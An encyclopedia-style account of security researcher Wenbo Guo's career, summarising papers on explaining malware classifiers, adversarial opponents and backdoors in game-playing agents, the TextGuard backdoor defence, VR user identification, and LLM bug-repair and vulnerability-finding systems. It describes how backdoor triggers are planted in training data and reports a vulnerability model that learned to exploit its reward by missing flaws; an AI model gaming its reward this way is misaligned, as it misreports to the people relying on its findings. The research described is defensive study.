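# Wenbo Guo: career and research in AI security

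## Doctoral research on machine learning for security at Penn State (to 2022)

Wenbo Guo is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he holds the Zhu Chair. He works on machine learning for computer security and on the security of AI systems.

Researchers in this field use machine learning for security work and also protect machine learning itself from attack. Security work often relies on a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort new items into classes, such as malicious and harmless files. Other tools search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. Fuzzing finds these flaws by running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. A patch is a change to the program's code that repairs a flaw. Newer tools use large language models, which are trained on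 large amounts of text and can read and write prose and code. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes several steps by itself to complete a task.

Protecting machine learning means defending the model itself from attack. An attacker may alter a malicious file slightly so that a classifier passes it as harmless. Someone with access to the training process may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger in the input sets off. Attackers can target AI agents through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in data the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to take actions that earn reward, raises similar concerns. Explanation methods, which show which parts of an input led a model to its decision, can help an analyst check a malware alarm or a developer find out what the model gets wrong.

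### Education and the problems of the doctorate

Guo earned a master's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University under Xinyu Xing. The dblp bibliography, which lists him as *Wenbo Guo 0002*, dates the doctorate to 2022. His first papers with Xing appeared in October 2016 and were about neural networks that resist deliberately altered inputs. In 2018 he also worked at the security research centre of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. His work there included *Scrutinizing the Weakness and Strength of AI System* (Guo, Xing and Su, 2018), which presented techniques for explaining a model's decisions.

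In early 2022, while still a doctoral candidate, he gave talks about his research at Temple University (2022) and at Virginia Tech. In the abstract for Virginia Tech's *Seminar* (2022), he gave two reasons why machine learning had fallen short in security: security professionals could neither interpret existing models nor trust them under attack, and security data breaks assumptions those models rely on. His best-known doctoral paper addresses both problems by offering an explanation method for data on which the usual methods fail.

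### LEMNA: explaining one decision at a time

When a neural network flags a file as malicious, the analyst doesn't learn why. LIME was a common method of explaining such decisions for someone who could only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. It makes many copies of the input, each with a random subset of features blanked out, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear regression to those outputs and treats the features with the largest coefficients as the important ones.

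Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argued in *LEMNA* that this goes wrong on security data for two reasons. The boundary between classes in a deep network can bend sharply, so many of the altered copies land outside the small region where a straight line fits. LIME also treats features as independent, but the significance of a byte in machine code depends on the bytes around it, and the recurrent neural networks that process such sequences pick up this dependence.

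LEMNA replaces the single line with a weighted mixture of $K$ linear regressions:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(\beta_k x + \epsilon_k)$$

Here $x$ is the vector of $M$ features, $y$ the classifier's output, $\pi_k$ the weight of the $k$-th regression, $\beta_k$ its coefficients and $\epsilon_k$ a normally distributed error. Several straight pieces can follow a curved boundary much as a polygon follows a circle. To deal with dependent features, LEMNA adds a constraint known as the fused lasso to every regression:

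$$\sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

This caps the total difference between the coefficients of neighbouring features. A small $S$ pushes neighbours towards equal weights, so features enter the explanation in groups. For a product review that a model has classed as negative, LEMNA can return the phrase "not worth the price" where a plain regression might return only "not". If $S$ is large, the constraint has no practical effect.

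LEMNA can't calculate the best parameters directly, so it starts from a guess and improves it by expectation maximisation. It assigns each altered copy to one of the regressions, re-estimates each regression from its assigned copies (under the fused-lasso limit), and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. It then selects the regression that best matches the boundary near the original input. The features with the largest coefficients in that regression are the explanation.

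Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two tasks. The first was finding where functions begin in compiled programs, a basic step in reverse engineering. For this they used data from 2,200 binaries and four recurrent networks, one for each of four levels of compiler optimisation. For the second task, a multilayer perceptron, which is a simpler network, separated 4,999 malicious PDF files from 5,000 harmless ones using 135 features of their structure and metadata. LEMNA used 500 altered copies of the input and six regressions for each explanation. The team set $S$ to 0.0001 for the code and to 10,000 for the PDFs, because the PDF features depend little on one another.

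On the code classifiers, LEMNA's approximation had a root mean square error of 0.010 to 0.020, compared with 0.153 to 0.178 for LIME. On the PDFs, the error was 0.026 for LEMNA and 0.118 for LIME. This comparison somewhat favors LEMNA, because it measures the error of the whole mixture of regressions, while the analyst gets an explanation from only one of them.

Tests of the selected features are better evidence. With the top five of up to 200 features in a code sequence blanked out, the function-start detectors kept their original answer in at most 25 per cent of cases. With 25 features blanked out on unoptimised code, the share fell to 5.79 per cent. Copying the top five features of one PDF into a PDF of the opposite class changed the classifier's answer about 75 per cent of the time. On the PDFs, LIME did no better than choosing features at random.

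The explanations also made sense to people who know machine code. At the lowest optimisation level, 95 per cent of functions begin with the bytes 55 89 e5, which save the old frame pointer and set a new one, and LEMNA's output showed that the classifier had learned this pattern. When a classifier made a mistake, LEMNA identified the misleading bytes, and the team retrained the classifier with added samples in which random values replaced those bytes. For one of the code classifiers, missed function starts fell from 107 to 59 and false alarms from 129 to 62. For the PDF classifier, missed malware files fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. The added samples seem to come from the same test items the team used to count errors, so the gain on new files could well be smaller.

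### Criticism, and how to test an explanation

A year later Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared LEMNA with five other methods on four detectors: two for Android malware, one for PDF malware that followed Guo's design, and one for vulnerabilities in source code. LIME and its relative SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, as LEMNA does. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) work from the network's internal parameters. These are the averages over the four detectors:

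| Method | Needs the model's internals | Accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (1 is best) | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
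| LRP | yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

The accuracy column shows how slowly the model's score falls as one removes the top features in order. A good explanation makes the score fall fast. Sparsity is high when a method gives most features a relevance near zero, which leaves the analyst less to read. Stability is the overlap between the top features from repeated runs on the same input.

In Warnecke and colleagues' comparison, LEMNA did worse than LIME in every column of the table. On PDF malware, where Guo and colleagues had found LIME no better than chance, LIME scored 0.257 for accuracy and LEMNA scored 0.405 (lower is better). For one malicious Android app, LEMNA marked 2,048 features as relevant, while LRP marked 14. Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP, or LIME for anyone without access to the model's internals.

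Some of this is open to dispute, because Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA, with three regressions instead of six, and none of their detectors looked for function starts. LEMNA's average time also comes almost entirely from one detector that processes whole Android apps; on the other three it took between 2.6 and 6.1 seconds. But the different settings are a weak defence of LEMNA, since Guo and colleagues had reported that their results hardly changed with four regressions or a looser $S$. Their better argument was that analysts often work with pre-trained models whose internals they cannot access. Warnecke and colleagues replied that a security system usually computes predictions and explanations in the same place, where the network is available, and that an outsider can often train a substitute from the model's outputs.

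*SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, compared LEMNA with LIME and SHAP. It effectively turned off LEMNA's fused lasso because the data were not sequential. For one network traffic record, each method ranked a different feature first. Explanation methods often disagree in this way, which makes the choice of test important.

Guo and his critics had both tested explanations by removing the supposedly important features and observing the model's output. After leaving Penn State, Guo returned to the weakness of this test in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), a paper he co-authored that was published at a machine-learning conference in 2025. The paper's starting point is that a photograph with black patches resembles nothing in the training data, so the model may change its answer because the picture is strange, whether or not the missing pixels mattered.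 An earlier remedy, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs without the features that an explanation names. But the shape of the removed region can then reveal the class, and every explanation method needs its own retrained model.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the model once on inputs with randomly chosen elements removed, up to a fixed fraction of each input. To score an explanation, they remove a random subset of the features it marks as important, up to the same fraction of the input, and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. The altered inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning, and the random removals in fine-tuning don't depend on any explanation method.

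To test the score, they added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so they knew the correct order of quality in advance. On the scale they used for removing important features, −1 means perfect agreement with that order. For one explanation method on a standard set of small photographs, plain removal scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both ranked the explanations in nearly reverse order. F-Fidelity scored −0.60. On a set of short texts, plain removal did as well as F-Fidelity.

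So the accuracy figures on both sides of the LEMNA dispute call for some caution. Zheng and colleagues worked with images, time series and text, not malware or machine code, and their results do not show whether LEMNA or LIME would score higher on a better removal test. The criticism that LEMNA is unstable between runs still stands, because it does not depend on removal.

### Inputs unlike the training data, and poor labels

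Explaining a classifier's decision is of little help if the classifier should not have made one. Attackers keep writing new malware, and a classifier will assign a new family to one of the classes it already knows, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers call this change in the data concept drift. In 2021 Yang, Guo and colleagues introduced *CADE*, a system that detects drifting inputs and explains what sets them apart.

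CADE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_i,x_j}\left[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\,(m-d_{ij})_+^2\right]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt input and $d_{ij}$ the distance between the compressed forms of two inputs. The value of $y_{ij}$ is 0 if the two belong to the same class and 1 if they do not, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. The first term keeps the compression faithful. The second draws members of a class together and pushes members of different classes apart, up to a distance $m$; $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms.

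For a new input, CADE computes the distance to the centre of each known class, takes the difference between that distance and the class's typical distance, and divides it by the class's spread. An input that scores above 3.5 for every class counts as drifting. The autoencoder is separate from the classifier it monitors, so a company can add it to a system already in use. However, this separation also means that CADE does not consider the patterns the classifier relies on.

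LIME and LEMNA explain the boundary between classes, but a drifting input often lies so far from any boundary that changing a few features does not move it across. CADE instead explains the input's distance from the nearest class. It replaces features of the input with those of a typical member of that class, and searches for a small set of replacements that brings the input as close as possible to the class's centre.

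Yang and colleagues tested drift detection on eight families of Android malware and three kinds of network attack, leaving out each family or kind in turn during training. They reported F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drifting inputs found and has a maximum of 1. CADE averaged 0.96 on each dataset. Transcend, an earlier drift detector, averaged 0.80 on the malware and 0.65 on the network attacks, and an autoencoder without the class-separating term averaged 0.72 and 0.74.

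The results for explanation were less consistent. On FakeDoc, an unseen Android malware family, swapping the selected features (about 45 out of 1,340) cut the average distance to the nearest class from 5.36 to 0.07, and 97.64 per cent of the samples then fell inside that class. In one sample, many of the selected features were permissions to read and send text messages, which fits a family known for signing victims up to premium SMS services. On a network attack, the distance fell from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.41 per cent of the samples ended up inside the nearest class. The team left LIME and SHAP out of the comparison, reasoning that methods with access to the original model usually do better, as Warnecke and colleagues had found.

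The security company Blue Hexagon let the team test CADE on 20,613 samples of Windows malware. CADE's F1 score was 0.95 when it was trained on ten malware families and the test included 160 unseen ones. The score fell to 0.87 with fifteen training families, mostly because CADE also flagged new variants of known families as unfamiliar. These counted as errors, though an analyst might want to see them.

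CADE assumes that its training labels are correct. In *FARE*, also from 2021, Liang, Guo and colleagues addressed cases where some attack classes have no labels or the labels are too coarse to tell one family from another. Their method uses clustering to sort attacks into finer groups than the labels provide, so that defenders can target each group with countermeasures.

DEEPVSA, which dblp lists as a 2019 paper by Guo, Dongliang Mu, Xing, Min Du and Dawn Song, applies deep learning to the analysis of programs after a crash. It supports value-set analysis, which estimates the values a program's registers and memory locations may hold. Song later became Guo's postdoctoral mentor at Berkeley, where Guo continued the reinforcement learning work he had begun publishing by 2021.

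### Awards and contests

LEMNA won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2018 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. Guo held an IBM PhD Fellowship from 2020 to 2022 and was a finalist for the Facebook and Baidu fellowships in 2020, according to Virginia Tech. He competed at GeekPwn, a hacking contest, in August 2018. Guo reports that he placed among the last six worldwide in the event on attacking and defending AI models and in the top ten in an event on data tracing.

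## Postdoctoral work at Berkeley and an appointment at Purdue (2022–2023)

After his doctorate, Guo became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, under Dawn Song, who works on computer security and machine learning. According to dblp, he was there in 2022 and 2023. He and Song had been publishing together since 2019. He belonged to two Berkeley groups, the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI) and the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR).

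He also gained new co-authors in these years. He worked on defences against backdoors with Jinyuan Jia, of the University of Illinois and Penn State, and Bo Li, also of Illinois, who later started Virtue AI with Song. Another new co-author, the Berkeley researcher Vivek Nair, led a series of studies on privacy in virtual reality.

### The Purdue appointment

In *Purdue CS welcomes nine new faculty members* (16 September 2022), Purdue University announced that Guo and Sooyeon Jeong would join its computer science department in fall 2023, after their postdoctoral work. A year later, in *Purdue CS introduces new faculty member* (25 September 2023), Purdue welcomed only Jeong. She is also the only computer science entry in the university's *New Faculty at West Lafayette, Fall 2023* (2023). The university compiled that list from new faculty members' own replies, so Guo's absence from it is only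 weak evidence that he did not join.

Other records conflict about Guo's affiliation. dblp lists Purdue for 2023. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) listed only Berkeley that August. In November, *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) listed both Berkeley and Purdue for him, with a Berkeley email address. The short biography on Guo's own website goes from Berkeley to Santa Barbara without mentioning Purdue. No source settles whether he took up the Purdue post.

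### Opponents trained to defeat a game-playing agent

Guo began working on game-playing agents at Penn State. These agents use reinforcement learning to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what they observe. If a company releases such an agent as the default opponent in a game, an attacker can play against it any number of times and train another agent until it wins. The attacker needs to see only the released agent's observations, moves and rewards, and doesn't have to alter that agent, tamper with the game or look inside the agent's network.

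Adam Gleave and colleagues published the first attack of this kind. They trained the opponent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. According to Guo and colleagues, the opponent sometimes beat its victim but had a low winning rate, because PPO did little to direct it towards the victim's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Xian Wu, Guo, Hua Wei and Xing also rewarded the opponent for making the victim act differently from how it otherwise would have. This pushed the victim into poor moves, and the attack succeeded much more often.

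That attack and Gleave's were designed for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Also in 2021, Guo, Wu and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* and changed the training goal accordingly. The resulting opponents exploited their victims more effectively and could take advantage of unfairness in a game's rules. A third paper from that year, BACKDOORL, by Lun Wang, Guo, Song and others, planted a backdoor in an agent and used the opponent's moves as the trigger.

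One defence is to retrain the victim on games against the hostile opponent. Guo and colleagues had found in 2021 that this made the victim more resistant, but by 2023 they considered it inadequate because the attacker can train a new opponent against the retrained victim. Repeating the exchange many times doesn't reliably help, because even in simple games the two sides may keep adapting to each other without reaching stable strategies.

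### PATROL: a limit on the damage

PATROL aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If the first player favours heads, an opponent who keeps choosing tails will win on average. If the first player chooses heads half the time, the average result is zero whatever the opponent does.

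For zero-sum games in general, let $V(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the first player's expected long-term reward when the players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. At an equilibrium $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$,

$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2^*) \le V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \le V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)$$

for every $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The right-hand half is the defence: no opponent, however the attacker trained it, can push the first player's reward below the equilibrium value. The left-hand half gives the second player the same protection.

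The usual method, self-play, trains an agent against copies of itself. PATROL instead keeps several pairs of agents. In each round, it finds the strongest available opponent for each agent and uses PPO to improve the agent against that opponent. A neural network estimates the long-term reward from recorded games. As training continues, the gap between what each side can gain from the other should shrink, which moves the pair towards an equilibrium.

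Guo and colleagues proved that the final pair satisfies the inequality above up to an error $\varepsilon$, so an attacker can push the agent at most $\varepsilon$ below the equilibrium value. This error comes from the estimate of long-term reward and shrinks as the number of recorded games grows. The proof assumes a two-player zero-sum game in which both players move at the same time and the attacker controls only the opponent. It also requires a limit on the learning rate and a smooth, differentiable estimate of the reward.

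This guarantee is weaker than a promise that the agent won't lose, because the equilibrium value depends on the game and may be low. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated contest between two humanoid robots, PATROL's agent for one side won only 24 per cent of games against PATROL's agent for the other. If that pair was close to equilibrium, the weaker side is guaranteed a winning rate of only about a quarter. The theorem also describes where training leads in the long run, but doesn't measure how far a particular agent is from that point. The proof does not hold for games in which players take turns, such as Go and poker, and team games remain future work.

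The experiments support the method, at least against known attacks. In seven small games with known equilibria, PATROL reached the equilibrium every time. The older methods settled on a fixed answer in at most 5 of 14 cases (one for each player in each two-player game), and some of those answers were wrong. The team then tested PATROL on six harder games: four robot contests, Pong and the strategy game StarCraft II. In StarCraft II, PATROL's agents beat agents trained by ordinary self-play in about three quarters of games.

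Guo and colleagues also trained hostile opponents against each agent, using Gleave's attack and their own 2021 attack on zero-sum games. On average, these opponents won less often against a PATROL agent than the agent's original training partner did, as expected near an equilibrium. Against self-play agents, the hostile opponents did better than the original partners. PATROL's advantage over self-play was hard to see in one contest, Sumo-Ants, where the attack rarely works anyway. PATROL's main practical drawback is the extra computation needed to train several agents for each side.

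Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues worked on the same problem. Their paper *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2024) offered another provable defence and considered attackers who control the opponent only partially. Guo continued to work on backdoors in reinforcement learning, publishing BIRD (2023), on finding and removing them, and SHINE (2024), written with Song, Li and Jia.

### TextGuard: outvoting a backdoor

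TextGuard applies the idea of a provable defence to text classifiers. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier of film reviews to label any review containing "cf" as positive. He can plant this backdoor by inserting "cf" into some of the training reviews and labelling those reviews positive.

Earlier provable defences divided the training texts among many classifiers and let them vote, so each poisoned text can corrupt one classifier. In one data set that Pei and colleagues used, poisoning 1 per cent of the texts means poisoning about 58, and the defence would need at least 116 classifiers to outvote the corrupted ones. Each classifier would then have too little data to learn from.

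TextGuard divides the words instead. It uses a hash function, which turns any word into a fixed number, to assign each word to one of $m$ groups, so the same word is always in the same group. This splits each training text into $m$ fragments, all with the original label, and the fragments from each word group train one classifier. The words in a fragment follow a fixed order unrelated to the original sentence, so an attacker can't hide a trigger in sentence structure. TextGuard divides a new text the same way, each classifier votes on its fragment, and the majority vote determines the label.

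A one-word trigger can corrupt only one group, even if it appears in thousands of training texts. Let $M_y$ be the number of votes for the winning class $y$ and $M_c$ the number for another class $c$. The attacker can't change the result as long as the trigger has no more words than

$$s = \frac{M_y-\max_{c\ne y}\left(M_c+I(y>c)\right)}{2}$$

where $I(y>c)$ is 1 if a tie would go to $c$, and 0 otherwise. Take nine groups and a vote of 7–2. A two-word trigger reaches at most two groups. In the worst case both belong to the majority and both switch sides, which leaves 5–4 and the same answer. A third trigger word could turn the vote into 4–5. The formula gives 2.5, or 2 if ties go to the other class, so both versions allow two words.

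The guarantee comes with much lower accuracy, because each classifier receives only fragments of a sentence. The table shows results for seven groups on a data set of offensive language, where the attacker wants normal texts to be classified as toxic. TextGuard's figures for texts with a trigger are guaranteed minimums.

| Training data | Method | No trigger | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
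| 10% poisoned, with false labels | no defence | 96.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% poisoned, with false labels | TextGuard | 76.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 12.3% |
| poisoned, but with correct labels | TextGuard | 82.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |

With false labels in the training data, TextGuard lowers accuracy by about 21 percentage points even when no trigger appears. The false labels also lower accuracy themselves, and the vote does not correct this. With 30 per cent of the data poisoned, TextGuard's accuracy without a trigger fell to 39 per cent.

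Pei and colleagues also built a more practical version, which has no proof. Its classifiers process the whole new text in its original order, and it separates only words that look like possible triggers. With clean training data, this version lost 2.5 to 3.0 points of accuracy on three data sets. In one test on film reviews, an attack that used a fixed sentence as its trigger succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time against this version and at least 97 per cent of the time against five other defences. An attack that rewrote sentences into a chosen grammatical form still succeeded 18 to 44 per cent of the time.

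This makes TextGuard most useful against short triggers and for tasks where individual words carry much of the meaning. Longer triggers require more groups, which leaves each classifier with fewer words. Hengzhi Pei and colleagues expected it to work less well for tasks such as question answering, where context matters more. The work was also the master's thesis of Pei, its first author, whom Li advised at Illinois. The team presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in early 2024.

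### Identifying people by their movements in virtual reality

The work with Nair used a classifier to expose a privacy risk. A virtual-reality headset and its two hand controllers record their position and orientation 60 to 144 times a second. In a shared game, this data goes to the game's server and to other players' devices, which need it to draw the person's avatar. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked whether those recipients could recognise someone from the movements alone.

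Their data came from Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. Players who install an extension called BeatLeader upload recordings of their games to a public scoreboard. With the administrators' help, the team obtained about 2.67 million recordings of 55,541 users in more than 40 countries. The largest earlier study had 511 participants, all in a laboratory.

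For each sliced block, the team summarised the movement of the head and hands in the second before and the second after the cut, using statistics such as the minimum, maximum and mean. They added 22 facts about the block and the cut, for a total of 232 features. These let the classifier compare how different people respond to the same task. The team trained it on 150 blocks per person, or five minutes of movement.

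One classifier for all 55,541 people would have needed nearly 4 terabytes of memory. The team trained a first layer of ten classifiers on about 5,500 people each, then a second layer of ten after reshuffling the groups, and combined their answers. A third layer separated people whom the first two tended to confuse. All the classifiers used gradient-boosted decision trees, which had outperformed neural networks in a trial with 500 users. The test recordings came from different sessions, nearly always on different days, so the classifiers couldn't rely on where someone was standing in the room.

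| Length of recording | Correct person identified |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 60 seconds | 92.78% |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

Height and arm length were among the most useful single features, but Nair and colleagues attributed 73.9 per cent of the classifier's information gain to movement and 22.9 per cent to fixed body measurements. Experience also made players easier to recognise, perhaps because practice had made their movements more consistent. The classifier identified players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

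The main limitation is that everyone was playing Beat Saber, a game of repeated and fairly similar movements. Some of the features exist only in that game, and Nair and colleagues did not know whether the result would apply to other applications. The test also covered only people already in the training data. It shows that someone with five minutes of a person's labelled movement can find that person again among 55,541 known users, which is easier than also recognising when a stranger has put on the headset. But some players probably had more than one account, which would have made the measured accuracy too low.

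Nair, Guo, Song and others then released a larger data set, BOXRR-23, with 4.7 million recordings from about 105,000 users. They also studied what personal attributes such data reveals, and their *Deep Motion Masking* (2023) describes a defence that anonymises a player's movements in real time.

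## The UC Santa Barbara laboratory and software that finds and repairs flaws (from 2024)

Guo joined the computer science department at UC Santa Barbara as an assistant professor in spring 2024. In a university article on new faculty, he said the move felt "like a dream come true". He had admired the department's Computer Security Lab (SecLab), run by Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel, since he started graduate school. He credited the lab with producing leading security researchers for decades.

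Guo said that after ChatGPT appeared, he turned to studying how to make large language models safe and how they could help solve security problems. One of his examples was a person who asks ChatGPT for a program and can't tell whether the code is secure.

Guo holds the Zhu Chair and still appears to be an assistant professor, with no public sign of a promotion in 2026. One UC Santa Barbara page has "Associate Professor" above his name but gives his title as assistant professor just below. The announcement of his December 2025 talk, *Agentic Systems for Software Engineering and Security Applications*, also lists him as an assistant professor.

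### The research group

Guo named his group SURFI, for "Security-gUided Reasoning and learnIng". He lists four doctoral students in it: Hongwei Li, Yuheng Tang, Yuzhou Nie and Kaijie Zhu (co-advised by William Wang). Li works on fuzzing with reinforcement learning and on automatic patching. Nie began with secure code generation. Tang and Zhu have worked on AI agents for software engineering, and Zhu has also worked on defending agents from attack.

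Li spent the first year of his doctorate at Purdue, from September 2023 to May 2024, and then continued under Guo at Santa Barbara. Guo's own time at Purdue is uncertain. Li's move would fit with Guo having worked there that year, but Li does not name his Purdue supervisor.

### PatchPilot: repairing a reported bug

Much of the group's work on repair uses SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects on GitHub. A system receives a project's code and a bug report, and must write a patch that fixes the bug and passes hidden tests of the program's other functions. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 reports, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 that people have confirmed are solvable.

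Some repair agents, such as OpenHands, let the language model decide what to do next. This is flexible, but the model's choices vary between runs and its repeated attempts cost money. Others, such as Agentless, follow a fixed procedure, which is cheaper but has to start again when a patch fails. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *PatchPilot*, kept the fixed procedure and added a way to improve failed patches. PatchPilot works in five steps:

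1. A language model writes a short program that triggers the bug, then checks and corrects it. PatchPilot runs the program and records the files it uses and any errors. The model also picks three of the project's own test files, which will later show whether a patch has broken something else.
2. The model looks for the faulty code, narrowing the search from files to functions to lines. It can use the results of the trigger program and look up definitions in the code. It then collects related code that it will need for the repair.
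3. The model plans the repair and writes a patch from the plan, with a syntax check after each stage. To get a variety of patches, PatchPilot asks for some plans that change as little as possible, some that also prevent similar bugs, and some with no special instructions.
4. PatchPilot runs the trigger program and the project's tests on every patch. The model judges from the trigger program's output whether the bug is gone. PatchPilot then ranks the patches, giving priority to those that fix the bug.
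5. If no patch passes every test, the model tries to improve the best one using its test results. If a whole batch makes no progress, PatchPilot searches for the faulty code again. It stops when a patch passes everything or it reaches a set number of patches.

Li and colleagues compared PatchPilot with other systems on SWE-bench Verified. All of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet except CodeStory, whose developers did not disclose its model.

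| System | Who chooses the next step | Bugs fixed, of 500 | Average cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchPilot | fixed procedure | 268 (53.6%) | $0.99 |
| Agentless | fixed procedure | 254 (50.8%) | $1.19 |
| OpenHands | language model | 265 (53.0%) | $2.19 |
| AutoCodeRover | language model | 259 (51.8%) | $4.50 |
| CodeStory | language model | 311 (62.2%) | $20.00 |

PatchPilot fixed only three more bugs than OpenHands, so its main advantage was its lower cost. The average cost includes bugs it failed to fix, so each successful repair cost about $1.85.

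The team measured how much each step contributed on SWE-bench Lite. A simple version that located the fault, wrote several patches and chose the most common one fixed 98 of 300 bugs. Better methods for locating faults and writing patches raised this to 116. Selecting patches using only the trigger program then lowered the number to 111, probably because some patches removed the bug but broke something else. Adding the project's own tests raised it to 125, and improving failed patches raised it to 136.

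The choice of language model made an even larger difference. On 100 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, PatchPilot fixed 19 with GPT-4o, 39 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43 with o3-mini.

Li and colleagues also argued that a fixed procedure gives more stable results. They ran PatchPilot and OpenHands three times each with GPT-4o on 45 bugs that both had previously fixed. PatchPilot fixed 30, 32 and 35 of them, at an average cost of $12.65 per run, while OpenHands fixed 15, 20 and 21, at $33.69. PatchPilot fixed more bugs for less money, but the evidence that it is more stable is weak, because the two systems' results varied by similar amounts and each ran only three times.

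### Co-PatcheR: dividing the work among small models

Using a commercial model means paying for every repair and sending private code to another company. *Co-PatcheR* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced PatchPilot's commercial model with three small ones. Each has 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

One model locates the fault and writes the patch, because both tasks involve connecting the bug report to the code. The other two use only the report to write programs that trigger the bug. One includes assertions, which are explicit checks for whether the bug has occurred, while the other omits them and judges a patch from the program's output. The team tried training a single model to write both kinds of test, but its tests were too similar.

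All three began as copies of Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, an openly available model. The team chose 2,000 bug reports from projects that were not in the test and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work through them in writing. They then trained the small models to imitate this reasoning, a method called distillation. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied further examples for the models that write tests. The team also trained the patch-writing model to review patches and correct wrong ones.

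Tang and colleagues discarded examples in which the larger model had reached a wrong answer. Earlier work on mathematics had found such examples useful for teaching a model how to reason, but here the small models also had to learn what a correct repair looks like. In another experiment, the team gave Claude the correct patch and asked for reasoning that led to it. Claude sometimes invented functions to fill gaps in the information it had, and the small model learned to do the same.

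Co-PatcheR fixed 46 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41 per cent for SWE-RL, a specialised model with 70 billion parameters. Co-PatcheR also runs only one of its models at a time, so it needs less computing hardware. It still did worse than PatchPilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though it chose from 60 patches per bug and PatchPilot chose from 12. Co-PatcheR doesn't need a commercial model to make repairs, but its training depended on two.

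Guo reports that PatchPilot ranked among the top five open-source tools on SWE-bench Verified, and that PatchPilot with Co-PatcheR ranked second among systems using openly available models. Both rankings date from 2025, so they are not current as of late 2026, and each covers only one category of system. OpenAI, for example, had already reported a score of 71.7 per cent for its o3 model when Li and colleagues published PatchPilot, but had not disclosed the cost or how the system worked.

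### VulnLLM-R: finding flaws that nobody has reported

PatchPilot and Co-PatcheR need a bug report, which an undiscovered vulnerability doesn't have. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find such flaws. It reads a piece of code, reasons in writing about what the program might do, and names the type of vulnerability if it finds one.

The training again used distillation, this time from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The team gave each model every example eight times and kept the shortest reasoning that led to the right answer. If every attempt failed, they tried again with written advice about that type of flaw. For code that lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, for example, the advice was to check how the program handles file paths. Retrying with advice produced about 30 per cent more usable examples.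 The small model was trained on the reasoning, but the advice was left out of its training data. In a final round, it was trained on summaries of the reasoning, which made its answers shorter and faster.

At first, the team's only examples of harmless code were repaired versions of vulnerable functions, which often differed from the originals by a few lines. The model learned shortcuts from these small differences, so the team added ordinary functions that had never contained the flaw.

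Nie and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for detecting a flaw and naming its type correctly. The model began to miss many more flaws. They suspected that it had learned to exploit the reward, because calling code harmless was safer than reporting a flaw and getting the type wrong. They did not use this method to train the final model.

On short pieces of code, VulnLLM-R did better than the commercial models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also beat CodeQL and Infer, two established tools that look for flaws without running the program. To find out whether reasoning helped, the team trained another version to give only the answer. The table shows the F1 scores of both versions (1 is the maximum).

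| Test | VulnLLM-R | Version without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Python, all flaws | 0.723 | 0.797 |
| Python, types of flaw not in training | 0.719 | 0.497 |
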